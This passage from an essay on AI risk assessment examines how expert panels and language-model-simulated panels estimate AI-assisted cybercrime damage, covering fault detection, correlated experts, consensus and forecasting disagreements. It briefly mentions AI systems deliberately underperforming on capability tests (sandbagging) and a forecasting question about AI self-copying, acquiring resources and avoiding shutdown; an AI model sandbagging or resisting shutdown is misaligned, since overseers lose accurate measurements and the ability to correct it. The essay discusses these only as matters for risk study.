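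Suppose the invented model's baseline of $168m covers only 56% of the damage from attacks of this kind because the analysts left out some routes. The true total would be $300m. A reviewer who judged omissions as the mechanics did would think the model covered about 78% of the damage and put the total at about $214m. It may still be worth asking reviewers what share of attacks would follow a route outside the model, but organisers should expect the answers to be too low. Doubling the answers would be a guess, because the ratio comes from one experiment on cars and may not hold for crime.

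A model can also omit something that isn't an attack step. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they assume tests of AI systems give accurate results. Testers may fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would reveal a massive common cause of underestimation across all their models. But a ransomware specialist looking for a missing step in one scenario would have little reason to mention the accuracy of these tests, because testing isn't something that attackers do.

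### Planting more errors, and different ones

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that SaferAI's perfect score would not be repeated in further tests. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors planted in the first paper they were given. Scientific papers differ from risk models, and the errors were methodological, but the study tested hundreds of reviewers instead of one.

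An organiser could improve on SaferAI's test without much more work. Suppose five reviewers each receive a register of 12 entries with four planted faults:

- a value that is too high;
- a value that is too low;
- a value with the wrong condition, such as a chance for step 4 that applies to attempts in general;
- a known attack route that the organisers have taken out.

The organisers alter different entries for different reviewers, so that some see the sound version of an entry and others see the faulty one. Comparing how often reviewers object to each version gives both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The five reviewers have 20 chances between them to detect a fault. If they caught all 20, the lower end of the interval for the detection rate would be about 86%, treating the 20 as independent. The results for missing routes would be kept separate from those for wrong values.

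Reviewers should know that a register may contain planted faults. If the organisers say so before every review, including those with no planted faults, the warning won't set the tests apart from ordinary reviews. The organisers also have to reveal the faults before anyone uses the figures.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones are left, a method the programmer Harlan Mills proposed for software in the early 1970s. If reviewers find six of ten planted errors, along with nine real ones, their detection rate is about 60%, so there are probably about 15 real errors, of which about six are still to be found. The estimate is right only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Analysts can easily plant a wrong number, but they cannot plant the omission of a route that nobody has thought of.

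### Asking for the reviewer's own list first

Seeing the model may limit what reviewers think of, so the organisers can question them before showing it. Each expert gets a short description of the attackers, the targets and the harm, and lists every route to that harm they can think of. The organisers then compare the lists with the model. If a listed route seems to be missing from the model, the expert who listed it can say whether it is a real omission or is included under another name.

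No experiment has yet shown that this improves an AI risk model, so the case for it is indirect and rests mainly on the fault-tree results. Experts should also write their lists separately, because psychologists have found that people who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that waiting for others to finish speaking accounts for much of the difference.

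Prompts can make the lists longer. Slovic and colleagues describe several ways technical experts have overlooked routes to disaster. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose. Reviewers of the invented model could likewise ask what single event could make several steps easier at once, and how attackers would respond to a new defence.

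A more systematic method is to search by category. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others for doing this without starting from a ready-made set of scenarios. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace routes to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the possible harms, and consider what could go wrong through incompetence as well as competence. This is likely to find more than an unprompted list would, but Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

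### Premortems

A premortem asks people to imagine that a plan has already failed and to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007 as a way for project teams to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. To review the invented model, a facilitator would say, "A year has passed, and the damage was five times what we predicted. Write down what happened." After a few minutes the experts would read out their explanations, and the analysts would check each one against the register. In a second round, the experts could suppose that the damage was only a fifth of the prediction, because otherwise the exercise would produce only reasons to raise the figure.

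Premortems have less research behind them than their popularity suggests. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific events, for an outcome they took as certain than for one that might happen. Whether the outcome was in the past or the future made little difference. Klein and two colleagues reported in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. Neither study shows that people's explanations were correct, and lower confidence is an improvement only if it was too high before. But a premortem takes only about half an hour, so finding one real omission is enough to make it worthwhile.

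### Estimating the faults nobody found

To estimate how many faults reviewers have missed in a risk model, analysts can use the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. For a risk model, two reviewers look for faults separately, and the faults that both find correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

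Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, and that 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 10 faults are half of all there are, the total is 20. In general:

estimated total = (first reviewer's faults × second reviewer's faults) / faults in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

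Together, the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, which leaves about four of the estimated 20 undiscovered. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. The estimated total would have been 24 if both reviewers had found five of the same faults instead of six, and 17 if they had found seven. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the total that extends up to about 25.

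The formula assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no easier than the rest for the other reviewer to find. In practice, some faults are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone. Suppose a model has ten conspicuous faults, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each reviewer would find about 12 faults, about 8.4 of which the other would also find. The formula would estimate a total of about 17 faults. The reviewers would already have found about 16 between them, so the analysts would think they had nearly finished when about 24 faults remained.

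Faults that neither reviewer could find have no effect on the estimate. If the first example contained ten more of these, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20, although the true total would be 30. Experts who have seen the same attacks are likely to share such blind spots. Slovic and colleagues recount that the geographer Robert Kates noticed something similar in 1962 among people on flood plains. The recent floods these people had experienced seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about, and they found it hard to imagine a flood that had never happened.

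The formula can also give too high a total. This would happen if a police investigator and an AI specialist each concentrated on their own field, because they would find few of the same faults. Unfounded objections would also raise the total, because the other reviewer is unlikely to make the same mistake. The analysts should therefore ask both reviewers to cover the same entries, and discard unfounded objections before counting. They also have to keep the reviewers apart until both have finished. If the two compared notes halfway through, they would report more of the same faults, which would lower the estimate even though they had found no more faults between them.

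## How much does expert agreement count as evidence?

Two reviewers who compare notes will agree more often, even if neither has learned anything new about the model. A whole panel can also agree more because its members have read the same reports, trained in the same field or listened to the same persuasive colleague. If 20 specialists all put step 1 of the invented model near 0.8, their agreement might count for almost as much as 20 separate investigations, or for hardly more than one, depending on how independently they reached their estimates.

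### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Averaging cancels many of the experts' mistakes if they make them separately, but far fewer if the mistakes are related. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, every expert's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of n experts then has this variance:

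σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent experts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts on the panel | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.4 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

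If the correlation between experts' errors (r) is 0.4, 20 experts provide as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that number above 1/r, or 2.5. A correlation of 0.4 means, in effect, that 40% of the variance in each expert's error comes from something they all share, such as the same misleading data. Averaging shrinks the other 60% but not the shared part. The typical error of the 20-expert average is therefore about 66% of one expert's, compared with 22% if the experts were independent.

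A shared error moves every answer the same way and leaves the spread between them unchanged, so an analyst can't detect this problem from the panel's answers. An analyst who used that spread to estimate the average's typical error, treating the 20 experts as independent, would understate it by a factor of almost four. Estimating r requires many questions with known answers, which AI risk mostly lacks, so the 0.4 is only an illustration.

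The formula also assumes that the experts are right on average across many questions. If they all overstate every chance of success by ten percentage points, the average of a thousand experts' estimates will also be ten points too high.

Organisers can gain more from adding a different kind of expert than from adding more of the same kind. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much information an extra expert adds when their errors correlate with the existing panel's. Suppose ten security specialists whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are worth 2.2 independent experts. Ten more of the same kind would raise this to only 2.3. One equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 3.2 if the analysts gave the outsider about a third of the weight, or to 2.6 if they weighted all 11 experts equally.

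### Ten endorsements of one assumption

Reviewers often answer yes or no instead of giving a number. Suppose each reviewer is twice as likely to endorse an assumption if it is true as if it is false. The hard-to-please reviewer described earlier, who approves 20% of true assumptions and 10% of false ones, is an example. Each independent endorsement then doubles the odds that the assumption is true, so ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Analysts who started with even odds would end up 99.9% sure.

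But all ten reviewers might be relying on the same police report, which is twice as likely to support the assumption if it is true as if it is false. If they add nothing of their own, their ten endorsements multiply the odds by only 2, and the analysts should be 67% sure. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines this kind of dependence between experts who share information.

Reviewers who rely on one report can still add evidence by checking it. Suppose they check the report separately and, having read it, each is 1.5 times as likely to endorse the assumption if the assumption is true as if it is false. The ten endorsements then multiply the odds by 2 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 115. This is much more than the factor of 2 from the report alone, but only about a ninth of what ten independent endorsements would give.

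Shared misconceptions limit what even unanimous approval can establish. Suppose reviewers approve every true assumption, but misconceptions shared across the field lead all of them to approve one in every 20 false assumptions. Unanimous approval then multiplies the odds that an assumption is true by at most 20, however large the panel is.

Analysts can get some idea of how much the reviewers rely on the same evidence by asking each one for the main evidence behind their answer. If nine out of ten cite the same police count of criminal groups for entry 3 of the register, the analysts should report that beside the endorsements. They should also find out how the police made the count, which might be more useful than recruiting an eleventh reviewer.

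### Agreement that develops during a session

Structured sessions are designed to let experts influence each other, so their final answers are less independent than their first ones. In the invented session on entry 9, the standard deviation of the five answers, a measure of their spread, fell from about 12 percentage points in the first round to 9 in the second. Nearly all of that drop came from the expert who had misread the question. Correcting the misreading was worthwhile, but it gave the panel no new evidence about attacks.

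In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how social influence affected the estimates of 144 students in Zurich. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy, five times each, and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's individual answers, and some saw nothing. Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates more similar and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group's average noticeably more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, which would mislead anyone using the range to judge where the truth lay.

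Later experiments were more favourable to discussion. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that the group average became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. People whose first answers were far off revised them more, so the better-informed pulled the average towards the truth. When one person was connected to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's answer, accurate or not. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported on a live crowd of more than 5,000 people who answered general-knowledge questions, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

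These participants answered questions with known answers, and many of them must have remembered something relevant. Experts judging an attack that nobody has carried out yet may have less knowledge to share. The results still suggest that organisers should run several small discussions instead of one large one, as SaferAI did with the two groups in its pilot.

The record of the Delphi method is similar. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels usually converged, and that in 12 of 16 comparisons their final answers were more accurate than the average of a comparable group's separate answers. But panels also converge on answers unrelated to the evidence. In a 1971 study of priorities for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant included a bogus item that participants at first rated below average. After the researchers reported a falsely high group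 rating, participants rated it well above average in the next round. Fred Woudenberg concluded in a 1991 review that Delphi produces consensus mainly through pressure to conform.

For a risk model, it is safer to measure agreement in the first private round and use the second to collect corrected misreadings and new reasons. An expert who moves towards the group should say what changed their mind. An explanation such as "I had forgotten that victims often don't report attacks" gives the analysts something to check, unlike "I was an outlier".

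### When is consensus a sign of knowledge?

Philosophers have asked more generally when an outsider who cannot judge the evidence may infer that a claim is true because the experts agree on it. Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, answers that outsiders may do so when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. They first have to rule out some other explanations. The experts might be right by luck, they might all have been misled by the evidence or a shared prejudice, or they might have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. As an example of the last, Miller gives a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses of radiation because they feared losing the subject to physicists and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

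An obvious test of expert agreement is whether the experts reached their views separately. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement carries weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Probability theory gives the same condition. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement therefore adds no evidence for his opinion. Miller objects that this test undervalues groups whose members depend on each other because they divide the work and criticise each other's results.

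In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), Aviezer Tucker argued that knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among a group of experts if the group is large, nobody has coerced its members, and they share no interest or bias that could account for the agreement. On this view, it would be a remarkable coincidence if many different biases led to the same conclusion.

Miller thinks unrelated factors lead experts to the same mistake often enough to worry about. For example, doctors believed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

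Experts on AI risk could agree through a similar coincidence. A researcher who helped build a company's system may believe it is powerful for that reason, and a safety campaigner may believe the same because it makes the danger seem more urgent. Both would readily approve the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 at step 1. A panel with equal numbers of each would look balanced, but its agreement would be poor evidence for the 0.8.

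Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. Experts can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What to check on an AI risk panel |
|---|---|---|
| Social calibration | The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying | Did everyone mean the same thing by "can solve this exercise"? |
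| Apparent consilience of evidence | Varied lines of evidence all seem to agree, and the group is not suppressing or overlooking contrary evidence | Do trials, incident reports and benchmark scores point the same way, or did everyone use the benchmark? |
| Social diversity | The experts differ in background, interests and sources of money | Do people with no stake in AI companies or safety organisations agree too? |

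Existing AI panels only partly meet these conditions. Participants in SaferAI's pilot interpreted the question in different ways, so even those who gave identical figures might have been answering different questions. Miller compares this kind of agreement to delegates' acceptance of the document from a 1994 United Nations conference on population. They could all accept it partly because terms such as "women's empowerment" remained open to interpretation.

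Evidence on AI-assisted attacks is also less varied than a long reference list might suggest. Reviewers may cite different reports that all draw on the same benchmark scores or the same few incidents. Miller's condition requires evidence from different methods with different weaknesses. If a trial with real defences, an insurer's claims data and interviews with convicted attackers all supported 0.8, it would be hard to think of one mistake that would explain all three.

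Miller argues that social diversity is necessary even when the evidence seems varied, because whoever pays for the research may have influenced all of it. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study, which would lose its force if tobacco companies had funded all the studies. AI risk modelling is a small field in which a few organisations fund much of the work and the same people write several of the main papers. Organisers should therefore publish who paid for the evidence as well as who sat on the panel.

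A group can reach consensus without every member believing the result. Miller treats consensus as a joint commitment to accept a claim as the group's position. That describes a SHELF panel quite well, since its members may privately disagree with the distribution they settle on. It is therefore a mistake to quote the agreed distribution as the individual opinion of each member.

### Agreement between models

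A related dispute concerns climate models. In 2011 the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that agreement among today's models on an interesting prediction about the future climate does not by itself show that the prediction is likely or justify much more confidence in it. The models share simplifications and gaps in knowledge, and nobody chose them to cover the full range of what might be true. The prediction may still be well supported for other reasons.

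Dethier (2024) thinks she is generally right, but that agreement can be a reliable sign when the competing hypotheses exclude each other. It is unreliable when several hypotheses could be true together, as with overlapping ranges. Suppose that, with the invented limit of $300m, one panel estimates yearly damage at $305m, $310m, $315m, $320m and $325m, and another at $290m, $600m, $700m, $800m and $900m. Only the first panel agrees unanimously that damage exceeds the limit. But if each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the second panel is better evidence that it does. Counting how many experts agree ignores how far each estimate is from the limit, so a regulator should look at the estimates themselves.

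In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), Elisabeth Lloyd argues for giving agreement more weight. If many climate models differ in their construction but share one cause, such as greenhouse gases, and all reproduce the warming of the 20th century, their success is evidence that the shared cause contributed to the warming. She also requires independent evidence for the models' assumptions. Her argument is hard to extend to AI risk models, because there is almost no record of AI-assisted damage for them to reproduce.

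In seven of SaferAI's nine cyber models, current AI raised expected damage. Each model covers a different kind of attack, but all nine have the same basic structure, and one language model supplied the estimates of AI's effect in eight of them. Their agreement is therefore closer to a single opinion about AI than to several independent ones.

### A tournament that was meant to bring experts together

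The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was a large test of whether discussion produces agreement, as well as of forecasting accuracy. About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

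*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, for risks from all causes, the specialists' median forecasts were a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. The gap was wider for extinction caused by AI, where the AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, points out that the plan had been to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at shared predictions.

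Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot continue to disagree if they are ideal reasoners, start from the same beliefs, and know each other's current probabilities, know that the other knows them, and so on. So at least one of these conditions did not hold for the participants.

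Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet would forecast this way. That expectation doesn't explain as easily why they misjudged other people's opinions, though the misjudgment doesn't show who is right about AI.

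### Eight weeks between sceptics and worriers

Participants in such a large tournament may have spent too little time on AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 for 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Over eight weeks, they read background material, wrote forecasts, and talked online and by video.

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
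|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI will do humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

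The concerned participants' median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their forecasts to the arguments they had heard.

Both sides also expected very capable AI this century, so the sceptics' position did not rest simply on doubt that it would be built. The two groups were surprisingly close on a longer timescale. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics who see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The question behind the 30% and 40% estimates covered more than extinction, including a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, so it is hard to compare with the question about 2100. Even so, much of the disagreement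 seems to be about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which the project defined as questions, usually due to be answered by 2030, whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. Participants gave forecasts conditional on the answer to each crux, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* documentation describes. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that a system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before they took theoretical arguments seriously, while the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without them.

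Even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants. A hypothetical pair shows why a good crux may close so little of the gap. Suppose a concerned participant at 20% would move to 24% if the tests found these abilities and to 16% if they did not, while a sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1% or 0.02%. A positive finding would raise the sceptic's estimate eightfold, but the gap would grow from 20 to 23 points. If the tests found nothing, it would shrink to 16 points.

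The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' highest-ranked questions tended to be about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI systems. Further evidence on one group's main uncertainty might therefore not change the other group's views.

The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before expecting anything as drastic as human extinction. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It traces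 the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises about whether designers determine how a complex system behaves or its behaviour emerges without their intending it. Although a podcast and a forecasting project are very different settings, both analyses attribute the disagreement to general beliefs about how the world works.

### Why not take the midpoint?

A disagreement this persistent shows that the available evidence and arguments were not enough to bring two informed groups to agreement. At least one group must also be reasoning badly or starting from poor assumptions, because 20% and 0.12% cannot both be sensible estimates from the same information. The disagreement does not show which group that is, or that the truth lies between the two estimates.

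A value "between" the two forecasts also depends on how one averages them. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Both results depend on whom the organisers invited. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. If the organisers had recruited concerned participants who said 60% instead of 20%, the ordinary mean would have been about 30%, without any new evidence about AI.

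Some philosophers recommend meeting halfway in certain disputes. In David Christensen's example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have the same information and have been equally reliable in the past, so each should think the other is just as likely to be right. The argument depends on that record of reliability. Forecasters of existential risk have no such record on the question in dispute, and their accuracy on shorter-term questions did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk.

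Someone who gives the two groups equal weight because they see no reason to prefer either will also get 10%, but the figure then describes their own ignorance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. Asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably answer 1/6, counting only the side you know has a star, or 4/6, counting the three that might as well. The middle value, 5/12, would hide how little you know about those three sides. CSET recommends methods that report both the lower figure, called belief, and the higher one, called plausibility, because ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk.

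A range from 0.12% to 20% does not settle what a regulator should do, but the decision may not require an exact weight for each group. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If w is the weight on the concerned group's figure, the combined chance is 20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w), which passes 1% when w is about 4.4%. The regulator then only has to judge whether the concerned group deserves at least that much weight. For a more expensive precaution, worthwhile only above 10%, the weight would have to be about 50%, and the regulator would need a much better reason to trust one group over the other.

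## Can language models stand in for the experts?

SaferAI's nine cyber models needed thousands of estimates, and human experts can spend up to a month of part-time work on one model. SaferAI used human experts for one model and had a language model, an AI system that generates text, simulate experts for the other eight. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues saw three possible sources for such estimates: specialists, who offer the most valid answers but are scarce; professional forecasters, who might partly replace specialists; and simulated experts, which might replace or supplement human ones.

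A reader of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggested a simpler way to reduce the specialists' work: ask them directly about the outcome of interest. The reader guessed that this would also be more accurate. Each specialist would have 50 fewer estimates to make, but the answer would have no separate parts for the analysts to check or correct.

### How a simulated panel works

The organisers write a profile for each simulated expert and add it to the instructions for a separate run of the language model. Every run receives the same evidence, such as the baseline figures and a description of a benchmark task, and returns an estimate with reasons.

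SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five expert profiles. One example in Murray and colleagues' methodology is a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by attacking them and puts a strong emphasis on stealth. The model is instructed to consider first what a system able to solve the benchmark task could do for an attacker, then to give a plausible range, check for over- or underconfidence, and make a comparison with real conditions. SaferAI averages the five answers from a single round, because a second round made little difference to the quality of the estimates.

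Scalable Delphi, a method first published in February 2026, keeps the second round. Another run of the language model acts as mediator and summarises the anonymous answers and reasons without recommending a value. Each simulated expert then revises or confirms its estimate. The method's developers repeated SaferAI's ransomware study this way. A full run took about 11 minutes, compared with weeks or months for the human version, and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

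### Testing Scalable Delphi on known answers

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of estimates of AI-assisted crime, so Scalable Delphi tested its panel of language models on questions with known answers. For each of three cyber security benchmarks, the panel estimated one AI system's hidden score at a time, using the other systems' scores and descriptions. The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and they improved as the panel received more evidence.

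A panel that put every score 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1, so the size of the errors is more informative. On Cybench, the benchmark of security puzzles in SaferAI's pilot, the average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. The developers also grouped the estimates by size and compared each group's average with the true average. On the two benchmarks with 40 tasks, the gaps were no larger than chance would produce in a perfectly calibrated panel. The third benchmark has 1,507 tasks, enough to detect smaller gaps. Its average gap was between 2.1 and 4.5 points, while chance would rarely produce more than 0.6, so the panels were slightly miscalibrated.

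Memory of the published scores does not alone explain the language models' results. When the developers asked the models for the Cybench scores without giving them any evidence, the average errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1.

These tests show that a simulated panel can estimate a missing score in a table of similar systems. Estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool is a different task, with no neighbouring scores to work from. In Hanea and Nane's classification of seed questions, questions from a neighbouring subject with existing answers are a last resort.

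### Which humans do the simulations agree with?

The developers also compared their panels with human ones. In SaferAI's pilot, the final estimates of groups A and B differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by only 5 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. SaferAI's estimator had closely matched one of the two groups in both figures and reasoning, but Murray and colleagues describe it as consistent with the more conservative experts, which suggests group B. The two simulations of the same study therefore seem to have matched different groups, and a reader who saw only one of the results could take it as validation.

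On the ransomware model, the Scalable Delphi panels' estimates were close to the human medians for chances of success but not for quantities. The table gives the final medians for an AI system able to solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
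| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Both language models listed the same obstacles, including law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, but their totals differ by a factor of 19. An analyst who read only the reasons would not have expected such a large difference.

The third comparison applied Scalable Delphi outside AI, to a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the panels simulated by two language models both gave a median of about 65 mm, little more than half the specialists' median of 120 mm. The models differed this much from the specialists even though the study was already public when developers trained them, so their training data may have included its results.

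### SaferAI's checks on its own estimator

In December 2025, Otter Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI reported four tests of the organisation's estimator. Murray and colleagues summarise these tests and add a fifth, comparing its estimates of AI's effect from two benchmarks of similar skills.

| Check | Result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how long human teams needed for Cybench puzzles, from the descriptions | It picked up differences in difficulty | The link from puzzles to crime |
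| Raising the difficulty of the hardest task the AI system can solve | Estimated risk rose | The size of the rise |
| Changing the attackers' skill or the defences | Estimates moved coherently | The size of each change |
| Comparison with two groups of human experts | It matched one group closely | That group may be the mistaken one |
| Estimates from two benchmarks of similar skills | Within 3.6 percentage points of each other | Both estimates, by the same amount |

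The last check measures internal consistency rather than accuracy, so an estimator that answered 50% to every question would pass it perfectly. That estimator would fail the second and third checks, so the five checks together rule out more than any one check does. But an estimator that consistently halved AI's true effect could pass all five.

The second result also held less well in the full ransomware model. Murray and colleagues found that the estimator sometimes predicted a smaller effect for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they assumed such a system could solve the easier tasks too. They suggest that the estimator's predictions may have reflected each task's relevance to the attack, or may have reflected difficulty more accurately than their ranking did. The human experts' steadier answers are not clearly better, because the experts saw all the tasks together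 and may have felt obliged to raise their estimate for each harder task.

### Why the estimates of harm differed

On the ransomware model, SaferAI's estimator came within 6% of the human estimates for chances of success on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and these gaps multiply. If the estimator gave half the human figure for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage, its total would be an eighth of the human total. If all three were 70% lower, its total would be about 1/37 of the human one. This helps to explain how the two panels could agree on every step of the attack and still differ more than tenfold on the increase in damage.

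Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the reasons each side gave. The estimator's answers expressed much more doubt that an AI system able to solve all of Cybench would be useful to criminals, because the benchmark consists only of competition puzzles. Members of group B had made a similar argument in the pilot. The argument is sensible, but it does not fully explain the pattern, because the same doubt should also have lowered the estimated chances of success.

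Analysts cannot correct for this by scaling up every simulated quantity. SaferAI's estimator gave lower estimates than the human experts, while Opus 4.1, from the same developer as the estimator's underlying model, gave nearly six times the human figure for the number of attackers. Each language model would need its own correction, and calculating it would require the human panel that the simulation was meant to replace.

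### Ten profiles are not ten sources

Giving a language model a new profile does not give it new training text. Ten profiles on one model therefore share nearly all their evidence, which is the extreme case of the correlated panels described earlier. Scalable Delphi's results on the ransomware model show how little the profiles contribute. In the first round, estimates from different profiles on the same language model were 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while estimates from the same profile on different language models were 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. In a separate test on the pilot, replacing the five specialists with five copies of a general forecaster changed the combined estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

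Using several language models from different developers helps. Scalable Delphi recommends treating disagreement between models, along with the spread of first-round estimates, as a better sign of uncertainty than the panel's final spread. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, which may be why the models' errors on sea level matched, if they were errors. Human specialists share sources too, but they can also know things nobody has published, such as why the attacks they investigated failed. A language model simulating an investigator has no such cases to draw on. Jackson and colleagues note that specialists could supply this knowledge in writing for the model to take into account, but that still requires finding the specialists.

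### AI systems assessing AI systems

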